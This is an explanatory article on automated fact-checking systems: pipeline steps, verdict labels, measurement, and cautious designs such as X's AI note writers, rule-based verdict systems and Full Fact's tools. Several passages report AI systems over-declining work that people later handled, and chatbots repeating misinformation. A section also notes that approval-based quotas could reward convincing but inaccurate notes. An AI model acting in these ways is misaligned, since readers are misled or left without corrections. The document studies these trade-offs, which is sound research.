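# Automated fact-checking systems: cautious design, typical errors and what their verdicts can support

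## What automated fact-checking systems do

Automated fact-checking systems are programs that find factual claims, search for evidence about them and report whether the evidence supports them. A claim here means a statement about the world that evidence could show to be true or false. Journalists have long done the same work by hand. Newspapers check articles before publishing them, and organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain check what politicians and social media users have already said. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that checking a single claim by hand can take several hours or days, and far more claims circulate than people can check at that speed.

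Most systems are pipelines, chains of steps from finding a claim to publishing a result. The steps follow what professional fact-checkers do, though not all of it. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) count nine stages in the professional routine and find two largely absent from software: turning a loose remark into a precisely checkable claim, and correcting a verdict after publication. Systems do routinely match claims and justify verdicts, but nobody has stated a criterion for when the output of those steps is correct.

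### Two claims in the pipeline

Two invented claims show how the steps work. In a television interview, a minister says that recorded burglaries fell by 12 per cent last year. An anonymous account posts that an explosion has closed the central station of a large city. An hour later, no official has confirmed or denied it.

The pipeline first finds claims in raw text. Full Fact, which builds software for its own staff and for other fact-checkers, collects text from news sites, live television, podcasts and social media pages and splits it into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. A classifier then labels the sentences by type (quantities, cause and effect, predictions and so on), which cuts the number to tens of thousands. The burglary claim passes because it states a quantity, and the station rumour passes because it reports an event. If the minister goes on to promise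 that burglary will halve by 2030, that sentence is dropped because nobody can verify a prediction. Guo and colleagues would also exclude "I woke up at 7 am today", because no one can collect evidence for it, and "cubist art is beautiful", because it is an opinion.

The next step is choosing which claims to check. Researchers usually call a claim check-worthy if the general public would want to know whether it is true. Software typically scores each claim for check-worthiness and gives people a ranked list. Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021) report in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* that fact-checkers weigh the harm a claim might do against the effort of checking it. They add that popularity is a poor guide, because breaking news is often both popular and accurate. Both invented claims would probably rank high, the minister's because of who said it and the rumour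 because of the panic it could cause.

The system then looks for an earlier fact-check of the same claim and, if it finds one, can reuse the verdict. Exact copies are easy to catch, but paraphrases are harder. A match can also mislead if the facts have changed since the earlier check. Nakov and colleagues give the example of a claim about infection rates that is false today but true next week. Similarly, if another minister made the same claim about burglaries two years ago, the system should not reuse that verdict, because it concerns a different year. Matching only catches repeats and paraphrases, a limit that Vlachos and Riedel had already noted in *Fact Checking* (2014). A new claim, such as the station rumour, has no earlier verdict to reuse and needs its own evidence.

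Systems find that evidence through retrieval, the search for documents that bear on a claim. For the burglary claim, the search can be short because the national statistics office has a table showing, say, 250,000 recorded burglaries in one year and 220,000 in the next. Checking the claim against those figures then takes only arithmetic.

A general-purpose system has to find that table among many other pages. Dharamvaram and Hakak (2025), in *SANCTUARY*, describe one such system, which uses two fairly small large language models (LLMs). The first LLM makes a first guess about the claim, then drafts questions a fact-checker might ask and made-up passages that would answer them. These passages serve only as search queries. A keyword search runs each query against a store of web pages, which averaged 794 documents per claim in the development data, and returns the 125 best-matching chunks. A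 second search, by meaning, then keeps at most eight snippets per question. The second LLM reads the snippets, writes out its reasoning and picks a verdict. Dharamvaram and Hakak do not allow "not enough evidence" as a first guess, because a model that abstained so early would leave the later steps short of evidence.

The same search on the station rumour may return reposts of the original message, a local site repeating that there are "reports of an explosion", and some old pages about the station. Search engines make this worse because they rank pages by relevance rather than by how well they settle a question. *Show Me the Work* (2025) describes this mismatch in the retrieval step generally. One remedy is to judge the evidence before using it. The system in *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) reads the top three search results, searches again if they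 look insufficient, and has a separate component that decides whether the evidence is good enough to support a decision.

More searching does not help if the evidence does not exist yet. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015) tracked how long Twitter rumours took to resolve around nine events in 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. Every rumour began unverified. The median true rumour took about two hours to resolve and the median false one more than 14, and in 103 of the 330 conversation threads the rumour was still unresolved at the end. Because confirmations tend to arrive before refutations, a system that decides early is more likely to catch a true rumour's confirmation than a false one's denial. But waiting gives a claim time to spread. More than half the spread of some viral claims happens within ten minutes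 of posting, according to research that Nakov and colleagues cite.

Nobody ever publishes direct counter-evidence to some false claims. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before fact-checkers took it up, no page stated that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to write one. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil harvested from sharks. Glockner and colleagues examined 100 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 that text-based checking could not handle, mostly scam pages and manipulated images. Professionals had refuted only 20 of the other 75 with evidence that directly contradicted the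 claim. In 49 cases they had to establish what the claimant was relying on, which a system that only compares the wording of claims and documents cannot do.

Whether or not it has found evidence, the system then picks a verdict, the label it gives the claim. It labels the burglary claim "supported" and the station rumour "not enough evidence". The burglary claim is easy because one trusted table settles it, but many statistical claims are harder. Vlachos and Riedel discuss a statement by George Osborne, then Britain's chancellor, that real household disposable income was rising. Income was higher in 2012 than in 2011 but lower in the latest four quarters than in the four before, and Channel 4's fact-checkers rated the statement half true. Other claims seem checkable against official statistics, but no comparable statistics exist. Glockner and colleagues give the example of a claim about illiteracy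 among Moroccan women. LLMs are also still worse at verifying numerical claims than other claims, according to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a yearly competition among fact-checking systems.

The system then writes a justification for its verdict. For the burglary claim, two sentences giving both figures and a link to the table would be enough. Guo and colleagues consider the evidence alone a weak justification, because a reader also needs to know how the system got from the evidence to the verdict and what it assumed. In 2026 the CheckThat! competition asked systems to write complete fact-checking articles with citations. It supplied the verdict and the evidence, so the task tested only writing and citing. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), one of the entries, presents the full article as the output that professional fact-checkers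 could publish. Struß and colleagues report that LLM-written articles lag considerably behind expert ones, above all in building a coherent argument from the evidence, so fact-checkers probably could not publish many of them yet.

The last step is publication, where designs differ most. At Full Fact, journalists do the checking and publish the result. Other systems show their output directly to readers. In human review, a person checks the output before or after it appears. This would take a minute for the burglary claim. An editor reviewing the station rumour would most likely publish nothing, phone the station operator and run the search again later.

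### What the labels mean

The simplest systems label claims true or false. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" because systems often do not assess the evidence itself, and a claim that agrees with a bad source can be supported without being true. Thorne and Vlachos (2018), in *Automated Fact Checking*, likewise observe that automated approaches rarely consider whether a source is trustworthy. These approaches usually assume that Wikipedia or some other collection is reliable.

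Most current schemes add a third label, "not enough evidence". Some add a fourth for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, as in AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that many researchers now test on. Fact-checking organisations have their own graded scales. PolitiFact's has six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", and Kekatos and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to translate one organisation's scale into another's.

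A verdict of "not enough evidence" means that the search did not find enough to settle the claim, which may well be true. People do sometimes reasonably treat a lack of evidence as a reason to reject a claim. In five of the 75 cases that Glockner and colleagues examined, fact-checkers rejected a claim because no trusted evidence supported it. That inference works only if someone would have reported the event by now had it happened. Silence from the authorities is very weak evidence against an alleged explosion after an hour, but would be close to decisive after a week.

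Studies also differ in how they count the label "not enough information". In FEVER, a widely used set of test claims, it is one of three possible answers and is scored as right or wrong like the other two. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds it to PolitiFact's six ratings as a way to abstain from a verdict, and leaves it out of the main accuracy figures. Two systems with the same reported accuracy may therefore have given verdicts on very different shares of the claims.

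### Measuring a system

Four measures are common in this field. The base rate is the share of incoming claims that are false. Coverage is the share of claims on which a system gives a verdict. Precision is the share of its "false" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of all false claims that it flags as false.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. It gives a verdict on 600 and abstains on the rest. It flags 80 as false and is right about 60 of them. The base rate is 10 per cent, coverage 60 per cent, precision 75 per cent (60 of 80) and recall 60 per cent (60 of 100). The 40 false claims it missed count against recall whether it called them supported or abstained, so cautious abstention can lower recall.

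Precision depends heavily on the base rate of false claims. If the same system runs on a stream where only 10 claims in 1,000 are false, and makes mistakes at the same rates as before, it flags 6 false claims and about 22 that are not false, so its precision drops to roughly 21 per cent. This matters because researchers often take their claims from fact-checkers' archives, where false claims are much more common than in an ordinary stream. Glockner and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of the claims PolitiFact chose to check in 2021 were correct.

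### A short history

In 2014, Vlachos and Riedel divided the task into four stages: extracting statements, constructing questions about them, obtaining answers from relevant sources and reaching a verdict. They kept 106 of 221 statements that journalists had already checked, discarding those about causes or the future and others that nobody could assess objectively from available sources. In December of that year, a team began building ClaimBuster, which Hassan, Arslan and colleagues describe in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* mainly as a tool for spotting claims worth checking. It learned from past US presidential debates to distinguish claims worth checking, such as "He voted against the first Gulf War", from factual but unimportant ones, such as "Next Tuesday is Election day". It scored the 2016 debates live from television captions. FEVER, a test introduced in 2018, required systems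 to find their own evidence in Wikipedia and counted a correct "supported" or "refuted" verdict as wrong if the evidence behind it was wrong. Language models such as Google's BERT then greatly improved results on these tests, and LLMs later made it possible for one model to do the whole job. Mainstream chatbots can now search the web, and DeVerna and colleagues write that millions of people already use them to verify information.

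### Who the systems are for

Researchers have often been unclear about what automated fact-checking systems are for. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) read 100 highly cited papers for *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* and found that 56 per cent described the intended use only vaguely, for instance by promising to identify misinformation without saying what would happen to it next. About 22 per cent aimed at full automation, and 18 per cent at assisting people who write fact-checks. Smaller groups focused on readers or content moderation. Methods often fell short of these goals. Of the papers that aimed to replace professional fact-checkers, 81 per cent relied on classifying claims and only 31 per cent included any retrieval of evidence.

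When Full Fact interviewed fact-checkers from 24 organisations for a 2020 report, most did not expect to use automated verdicts in the foreseeable future. They wanted help finding claims, spotting repeats and gathering evidence. Nakov and colleagues attribute this reluctance to the fact that fact-checkers depend on readers' trust, which a few wrong verdicts could destroy. Full Fact's tools are limited to assisting fact-checkers, and more than 40 organisations in 30 countries use them. In one case, the software located the passage of vaccine misinformation in a two-hour podcast, and journalists did the remaining work.

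Platforms need to sort posts in bulk. Facebook has used user reports and the content of replies to predict which posts contain false information, and has updated its model with fact-checkers' feedback. On X, AI note writers draft corrections for people to rate. Developers instead need to check claims made by their own models. *CAAFC* (2026) describes a checker for both misinformation and false statements produced by LLMs. It breaks a text into sub-claims simple enough to compare with evidence individually.

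People who ask a chatbot whether something is true are using it as an autonomous judge, and usually no editor checks the answer before they read it. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims then circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction.

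## Design documents: how the systems are made cautious

People who design fact-checking systems often try to make them cautious. Such systems make narrow statements in flat language, cite a source for each, make no statement when the evidence is thin, and let people decide what readers see. Each choice guards against a particular error but has a drawback, usually that some false claims go uncorrected. Several developers have published their code, prompts or decision rules, so outsiders can see how these choices work in practice.

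### Five cautious choices

A narrow statement goes no further than its evidence. For the rumoured explosion at the central station, a narrow note might say that the operator's 3 pm bulletin lists every train as running. A broader note would say that there was no explosion, but a system should not conclude that just because a short search found nothing. However, a narrow note may miss what readers want to know. Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) point out in *GITSEARCH* that people may rate an accurate note unhelpful because it leaves out important context or addresses the wrong claim.

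Some developers also limit the topics their systems cover. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, the developer alexmahadevan describes a bot that handles only US politicians and US political misinformation. It looks for existing fact-checks before searching the wider web, and it writes only when the evidence directly addresses the post's claim.

Neutral wording keeps out opinions, which no evidence could settle, and makes it harder for readers to dismiss a correction as partisan. But readers can also mistake calm, orderly prose for a sign of careful work. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe an AI-drafted message at their own company that credited a lawyer with an appeal he had only written about. The message went out unchecked because it read naturally.

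Requiring a source discourages invented facts and gives readers something to check. X requires every note to include a link and fit in 280 characters. But a system that must cite a source can provide little information about false claims that no page addresses, such as the shark claim before fact-checkers took it up.

Abstention prevents verdicts on thin evidence, but it lowers coverage and often recall. Simply giving a model the option to abstain rarely makes it abstain at the right times. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that LLM judges under-use the labels "insufficient" and "conflicting" when their instructions allow them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) instead found that two models over-used the first label, there called "not enough information". The models were given the evidence for 300 claims, of which 45 warranted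 that label. One fairly small model gave it 93 times, and a model three times its size gave it 151 times. The prompt came from earlier work with the smaller model, which may explain part of the gap. Both models did under-use "conflicting". Of the 45 claims with conflicting evidence, the smaller model labelled seven correctly and the larger model labelled one correctly. A system's caution therefore depends a good deal on which model its builders choose.

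The last design choice is to let people decide which notes are published, so that a model's wrong note does not reach readers without human approval. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for X, where both humans and LLMs could write notes but only humans would decide which ones appear. Human review takes time and volunteers, and it protects readers only from the errors that reviewers catch.

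### X's Community Writer

Community Notes is X's programme in which contributors write and rate short corrections to posts. X shows a note publicly once its bridging algorithm has rated the note helpful. The algorithm favours notes liked by raters who usually disagree. Since September 2025, developers have been able to submit AI-written notes, which go through the same rating. In 2026, Indicator called the programme the world's largest live experiment in automated fact-checking.

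The biggest AI participant is the Community Writer, open-source software that wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes in June 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which released the software, so the paper is a developer's account of its own product. But the Community Writer uses the same public interface as outside developers and has to obey the same limits.

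Users in effect choose which posts the system considers, because X sorts posts into four feeds by how strongly people have signalled that they want a note. The smallest feed carries about 430 posts a day, each with several formal requests for a note. The largest carries about 24,400, and a post needs only one looser sign to enter it, such as someone asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. Posts also reach the largest feed sooner, at a median age of about three hours, compared with ten hours for the smallest.

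A small neural network called the Notable Post Model then selects posts by estimating the chance that each will end up with a helpful note. It bases this estimate on the post's text and age, how many people have seen and shared it, and the author's history. It does not estimate whether the post is false. A false post with few viewers will probably score low, because a note generally needs at least ten ratings to appear and few people would see the note to rate it.

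In the largest feed, 682,889 posts arrived over four weeks in June and 116,649 passed this filter, which therefore discarded 83 per cent of them. Miller and colleagues found that, before filtering, the feed contained 73.4 per cent of the posts on which a human contributor earned a helpful note. After filtering, it contained 55.8 per cent, so the filter removed about a quarter of such posts from the feed.

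Two LLMs then research each remaining post and draft notes in parallel. One is Grok 4.20 with a long prompt. The other, CN Grok, has a short prompt because its developers gave it extra training on Community Notes data. Both can search the web and X and open images and video, and either may decline to write a note. Each produces up to three candidates. A separate model, ClaimOpinion, picks the best candidate from each LLM by scoring how likely raters are to find that the note addresses the claim without adding opinion. The LLMs drafted notes for 76,787 posts in the largest feed, about two thirds of those they considered.

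Most drafts go no further. Three filters, called rejectors, examine every new draft:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is a version of Grok that its developers trained to predict whether raters will find a note helpful. It becomes more lenient as demand for a note grows, so the same draft, with the same evidence, could pass under a post that many people had flagged and fail under one that few had.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest helpful notes and its 100 latest failures. It rejects a draft only if the draft repeats a specific pattern found in the failures.
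- The Screenshot Rejector deals with posts that contain images or video. It receives pictures of the post and of every page the note cites. If the note says that a photograph is really from an earlier event, the cited page must show exactly the same photograph. A draft that fails the first time can still get through, but only by passing three more attempts in a row.

After these filters, the Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 posts from the largest feed, and raters found the notes on 946 of those posts helpful. That is about one helpful note for every 720 posts that entered the feed.

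| Posts at each step, 2–29 June 2026 | Largest feed | Smallest feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the feed | 682,889 | 11,995 |
| Passed the Notable Post Model | 116,649 | 11,995 (filter off) |
| Received a draft | 76,787 | 6,938 |
| Had a note submitted | 8,981 | 1,969 |
| Had a note rated helpful | 946 | 206 |

The two feeds have the same success rate, 10.5 per cent of posts with a submitted note, although requests for notes are far denser in the smaller one. Miller and colleagues achieved this by setting stricter thresholds for the larger feeds, where only 12 per cent of drafts passed, compared with 28 per cent in the smallest feed.

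If the software first saw a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again later, when users may have suggested sources. In the case of the station rumour, this would help only if the operator had said something in the meantime. The Community Writer also drafts a replacement one hour and three hours after submitting a note, if the note has not yet been rated helpful. A fourth filter, the Revision Rejector, compares the two versions and looks for a new claim, a better source, a stronger argument or tighter wording. The filter is strict, and of the 35,993 posts with a revised draft, only 1,363 had one submitted.

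Finally, the Community Writer deletes its own weak notes. Every 60 seconds it collects new ratings, grouped by the raters' usual viewpoint, and a statistical model estimates whether the note can still end up rated helpful. The system normally waits for five ratings but can delete a note after three if the model's confidence is very high. Early deletion saves volunteers' time, which is scarce. Among notes still undecided in June, 54 per cent had fewer than the ten ratings they effectively needed to appear. However, a few early raters could cause the system to delete a note that later raters would have found helpful.

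### Entry rules and the quota

Before an AI writer's notes can go to raters, X tests the writer's 50 most recent submissions. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and at least 98 per cent must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. The looser ClaimOpinion check requires at least 30 per cent of the notes to score above the 20th percentile of past helpful notes, and allows no more than 30 per cent to score below the 5th percentile. A writer can qualify even if 35 of its 50 notes score no higher than the 20th percentile.

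Of the 65 developer accounts that began this test, only five failed, all on the opinion check. Another 13 did not submit the required 50 notes. The other 47 qualified, and 32 of them went on to publish notes.

The daily quota probably does more to enforce caution. It depends on a writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

If raters found 14 of a writer's last 100 notes helpful and 4 not helpful, with 82 still undecided, its hit rate is (14 − 4) / 100, or 10 per cent, which allows 50 notes a day. A rate of 15 per cent allows 200, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500, ten times the allowance at 10 per cent. However, X also limits a writer's growth to five times its recent daily average.

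X calculates the rate over both the last 100 notes and the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day figure excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers are not penalized for choosing posts that few people saw. If raters found eight of a writer's last ten decided notes not helpful, X cuts the writer's limit to two notes a day.

The formula discourages doubtful notes as well as bad ones, because an undecided note adds to the total without adding to the score. It also gives writers a reason to delete notes early, since a deleted note still counts in the total but one that stays up and ends as "not helpful" also cancels out a helpful one. Human contributors have no such quota, and few would do well under it. By a similar count, 10.4 per cent of their notes become helpful and 9.0 per cent not helpful, which gives a hit rate of 1.4 per cent. An AI writer with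 that record would be allowed about five notes a day, the usual minimum.

X also uses the record to control access to the feeds. Access to any feed larger than the smallest requires at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5 per cent and no more than 10 per cent of notes rated not helpful. For the largest feed, helpful notes must also outnumber unhelpful ones by at least 100 over the last 90 days.

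### Working links and approving raters

X's entry check is a weak test of a source because it tests only whether the linked page loads. It does not test citation support, which is whether the page supports the claim it is cited for. If a note about the minister's burglary figures linked to the statistics office's home page, the link would pass even if the figures in the note were wrong.

Other systems go a little further. Singh and colleagues have one LLM search the web and write an article from what it finds. A second LLM, without web search, condenses the article into a note and may cite only addresses that appear word for word in the article. This should stop the second model from inventing links, but either model could still misread a real page. *CAAFC*, the checker that splits a text into sub-claims, does score citation support. An explanation earns one point if its links work, two if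 they are relevant and three if they support what it says. It can earn up to two more points for identifying the errors in the claim and two for correcting them. The pass mark is four out of seven, so an explanation that identifies and corrects every error passes even if all its links are dead.

On X, most of the filtering after the entry test is based on what people have approved of in the past. The Notable Post Model, the Helpfulness Rejector, the deletion model and ClaimOpinion all learned from past ratings or from which notes ended up rated helpful. CN Grok's extra training also used what people had found helpful. The Helpfulness Rejector can look things up, but its developers trained it to predict raters' reactions. Apart from the research that the LLMs do, only the Screenshot Rejector directly compares a note with its sources, and it works only on posts with images or video.

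Approval and accuracy overlap. The bridging algorithm requires support from people who usually disagree, which should filter out many one-sided notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97 per cent of the Community Notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But that study predates AI writers, and the link may weaken once software selects notes for approval thousands of times a month. Singh and colleagues already warn that helpful status can reflect a fluent style. Because the filters and quotas depend on ratings, a writer would gain quota for an inaccurate note that people across the spectrum find convincing, and would probably lose quota for an accurate note that many people dislike.

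### Declining before writing

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes an outside note-writing system, built by the two MIT researchers, that makes most of its cautious decisions before it drafts a note. The system published 1,614 notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026.

Li and Bakker used different models for research and writing. Grok-4-fast reads the post, the author's profile and the top replies, then searches the web and X. It returns a list of links with a line on how each page supports or contradicts the post. GPT-5-mini decides from this material whether the post needs a note and, if so, writes one using only the sources on the list. Because the list is separate from the note, Li and Bakker can tell whether a bad note came from poor research or from poor use of good research.

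The developers refined the prompts over about a month by reading the notes and looking for recurring mistakes. In the research prompt, they ask the model to find sources from the left, the centre and the right, and to check whether the author runs a parody account and whether the replies treat the post as a joke, because a model that reads satire literally will try to correct it. Raters still complained fairly often that a note was unnecessary. In *World's First AI Community Note*, another developer, nathanpmyoung, describes a plan to search by keywords instead of by the full post, because a post's wording is often biased and can confuse a model.

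GPT-5-mini can write a note, choose "no note needed" or choose "not enough evidence". It may write a note only if the evidence clearly shows that the post's central claims are wrong, or misleading enough to leave an ordinary reader with a false belief. The prompt has it choose "no note needed" if it is unsure whether a note is needed, and "not enough evidence" if it is unsure how strong the evidence is. Under these rules, it declined to write notes for 29.0 per cent of posts, which it judged unlikely to mislead, and for another 6.9 per cent because of insufficient evidence. The notes it wrote then had to pass checks of their links, length and ClaimOpinion score.

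Li and Bakker also looked at what happened to the posts the system declined. Of those it judged to need no note, 39 per cent later received one from a human contributor, and 8 per cent received one that was rated helpful. For posts declined for lack of evidence, the figures were 45 and 12 per cent. The helpful notes are the better measure of what the system missed by being cautious, since anyone can propose a note on anything. Some of its decisions may still have been right at the time, because evidence can appear later.

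This caution was also a bigger drawback in some subjects than in others. Human contributors later wrote notes on 94 per cent of the sports posts that the system had declined for lack of evidence and 73 per cent of those about AI-generated content, but only 33 per cent of the political ones. Part of the problem was missing tools, without which a system may report a lack of evidence when a person could find it quickly. Li and Bakker suggest adding reverse image search to help with AI-generated pictures.

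Declining early saves the work of writing a note, but one model then has to make a major decision from a summary of the evidence. The Community Writer drafts first and rejects 88 per cent of the drafts from its largest feed. This lets its filters assess an actual note, with its exact wording and sources.

### Taking the verdict away from the model

In all the note writers above, an LLM decides whether a post is misleading. Some other systems leave the final verdict to ordinary program code. The simplest is *CAAFC*, in which an LLM judges each sub-claim and a fixed rule combines the answers. The rule labels the whole text false if any sub-claim is false, and unverifiable if none is false but at least one is unverifiable.

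Such a rule is predictable, but it also magnifies mistakes. If the LLM wrongly calls 5 per cent of true sub-claims false, and these errors are independent, a text with ten true sub-claims has about a 40 per cent chance of being called false. The rule also depends on the text being split correctly. The paper's example breaks "Earth is a blue, flat star" into three sub-claims, one of which is that Earth is round. This is presumably a slip in the paper, but a model that made the same mistake would have the system check a claim that isn't in the text.

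Pavlíček and colleagues built a more elaborate version, which they call a Tribunal. It works on evidence that it already has:

1. Two LLM roles, an advocate and a challenger, propose quotations that support or refute the claim.
2. Program code checks that each quotation really appears in the passage it cites.
3. A third LLM role, the auditor, reads the quotations without knowing which way each is supposed to point.
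4. The code accepts a quotation only if the auditor's reading matches the original proposal.
5. If the accepted quotations all support the claim, the code returns "supported", and if they all contradict it, "refuted". Unresolved evidence on both sides gives "conflicting". If the code has accepted nothing, the system abstains.

The Tribunal's caution lowered the number of claims it got right. With the smaller model in every role, it gave verdicts on 166 of the 300 claims and was right on 78 per cent of those. The same model, asked directly for a verdict, decided 203 claims and was right on 75 per cent. Counting correct abstentions as well, the Tribunal was right on 164 claims and the direct method on 186.

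Some abstentions came from rules that made little sense for the claim. One claim was that tourism forms 24 per cent of Kenya's GDP. The evidence contained three figures, all between 8 and 11 per cent, and three models classified the claim as refuted when asked directly. In the Tribunal, the proposers quoted the figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. But a rule required the claim to include the period of any numerical comparison. This claim included no period, so the code blocked the finding and the system abstained.

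Checking that a quotation is genuine also doesn't guarantee that it is relevant. In another test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the real evidence and left only passages about other claims. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one of the remaining passages was about a prank website called React 365 and had nothing to do with veganism. Both proposers quoted it accurately but treated it as a refutation, the auditor agreed, and the code returned "refuted".

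The Tribunal removes the verdict from the LLM's control only in a limited sense, since an LLM still decides what each quotation shows. Versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85 to 95 per cent of claims, whichever models proposed the quotations. When the proposers stayed the same and the auditor switched between the smaller and larger models, agreement fell to between 72 and 75 per cent. The main benefit is the record, which lets a person see which quotations led to the verdict and judge whether they should have.

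Code can also overrule an LLM's verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) let an LLM choose the verdict, then applied rules that changed it to "not enough information" if the model had not shown adequate support. On 193 claims written from Wikipedia, the rules made almost no difference to accuracy. On 100 real-world claims, they reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

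Most of that loss came from a rule meant for claims about what somebody said. The rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. When a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checked who had made the statement and when. A claim that 35 per cent of revenue "goes to states" triggered this check because the program treated "states" as a verb of speech.

Hobbs and Hinson's product, GauntletScore, uses a fixed rule to combine answers from several models. It sends questions about each part of a claim to two or three models from different companies. It starts at even odds and shifts them by a limited amount for each answer. An answer against the claim counts only if a second model's answer matches. Hobbs and Hinson chose this trade-off because, they argue, flagging true statements wastes experts' time and teaches people to ignore the checker.

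On a sample of 2,992 statements, GauntletScore accepted 82.5 per cent of those the source document supported, while the strictest of its three models accepted 79.7 per cent when working alone. But GauntletScore caught slightly fewer of the unsupported statements, 77.5 per cent against 79.5 per cent. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell the product, have released its answers but keep its prompts, rules and thresholds secret, so outsiders can confirm the score but cannot rerun the system.

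### Leaving the verdict to journalists

Full Fact's tools find claims and spot repeats of ones that fact-checkers have already examined, but they don't give verdicts. Users choose which sources to monitor. An earlier version spotted repeats partly by checking whether two sentences mentioned the same people, organisations and numbers. Full Fact has since added a generative model, which needs fewer examples and is easier to adapt to new languages. When several MPs repeated a misleading claim about migrant numbers, the tools found the repeats and staff asked the MPs to correct the record.

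The software can still make mistakes, but they are less dangerous. A false match wastes a few minutes of a journalist's time. A missed claim is worse, partly because nobody may notice it, but it does not put a wrong verdict in front of readers.

The drawback is that output depends on how many journalists are available. After Full Fact introduced the tools to 25 Arabic-speaking organisations, those organisations published a little over 200 fact-checks of claims found with the tools. In four weeks, the Community Writer's notes were rated helpful on 946 posts from a single feed, although a 280-character note takes much less work than a fact-checking article.

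## Theory: what a pipeline can guarantee

Suppose a pipeline has found the statistics office's table for the minister's burglary claim. It could report its result in at least four ways:

1. The claim is true.
2. The retrieved sources support the claim.
3. The search found no source that contradicts the claim.
4. In testing, 94 per cent of verdicts like this one proved right.

These four rest on different evidence, and a system can often justify one without the others. A hurried reader may still take each to mean that the claim is true.

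### What each statement needs

To state that a claim is true, a system needs accurate sources, a correct reading of both the sources and the claim, and some assurance that no missing evidence would change the answer. Software that reads documents cannot supply all of this. For example, if police forces had stopped recording some burglaries, a table of recorded burglaries would show a fall that never happened. Human fact-checkers face much the same limit. Kekatos and colleagues cite an ethnography of American fact-checkers, who establish truth by comparing a claim with a web of accepted sources rather than directly with the world.

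"The retrieved sources support the claim" is easier to defend than "the claim is true". Anyone with the citation can check it by comparing the claim with the documents, and it stays correct even if a statistics office that supplied the figures turns out to have miscounted. The system still has to decide what the claim means.

The result "no contradicting source found" describes a search, so it needs a record of where the system looked, what it searched for and when it stopped. Kekatos and colleagues suggest a "coverage contract", a promise that the system considered every relevant document in a named set of sources up to a stated time. They think nobody could make that promise for the whole web.

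A search that finds no evidence against a claim supports the claim only to the extent that such evidence would exist if the claim were false. Glockner and colleagues discuss a claim that the politician Ron DeSantis was never asked about coronavirus. If he was asked, an interview transcript probably shows it, so a thorough search that finds none is fairly good evidence that he wasn't. An empty search is much weaker evidence for the shark claim, which nobody had a reason to deny. The same problem affects software that looks for signs of manipulation in images. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that finding none does not show that a picture is authentic, since it may come from a generator that is new to the software.

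Systems can also make the opposite mistake and treat a missing document as proof that a claim is false. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested LLMs on spotting made-up references in scientific papers. With access to reference databases, GPT-5.1 caught more of the fakes but tended to flag a reference as soon as one search came back empty. It wrongly flagged 48 per cent of the genuine references, up from 41 per cent without the databases.

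The statement about testing needs a sample of claims with known answers, and the sample has to resemble the claims now coming in. Even then, it describes the verdicts as a group, so a 94 per cent success rate cannot show whether the burglary verdict is correct.

### Steps without a criterion of correctness

Kekatos and colleagues argue that automated verdicts usually lack a warrant, meaning a separate record of what the system guarantees and on what grounds, which someone else can check. They surveyed 121 works published through August 2026 and found no general definition of when two claims count as the same, when a precise version of a claim is faithful to the original, when the evidence entails the published explanation, or how a verdict should change when new evidence arrives.

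Constructing a precise claim matters because evidence cannot settle a vague one. The survey's example is "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025". Before checking it, someone has to choose the population, the exact period, the measure and the version of the data. A fall in the rate from 5 to 4.5 per cent makes the claim true if "10%" means a tenth of the old rate, but false if it means ten percentage points. After these choices, only arithmetic remains. Some software rewrites a sentence so that it makes sense on its own, for instance by replacing "he" with a name, but that does not specify the period or the measure.

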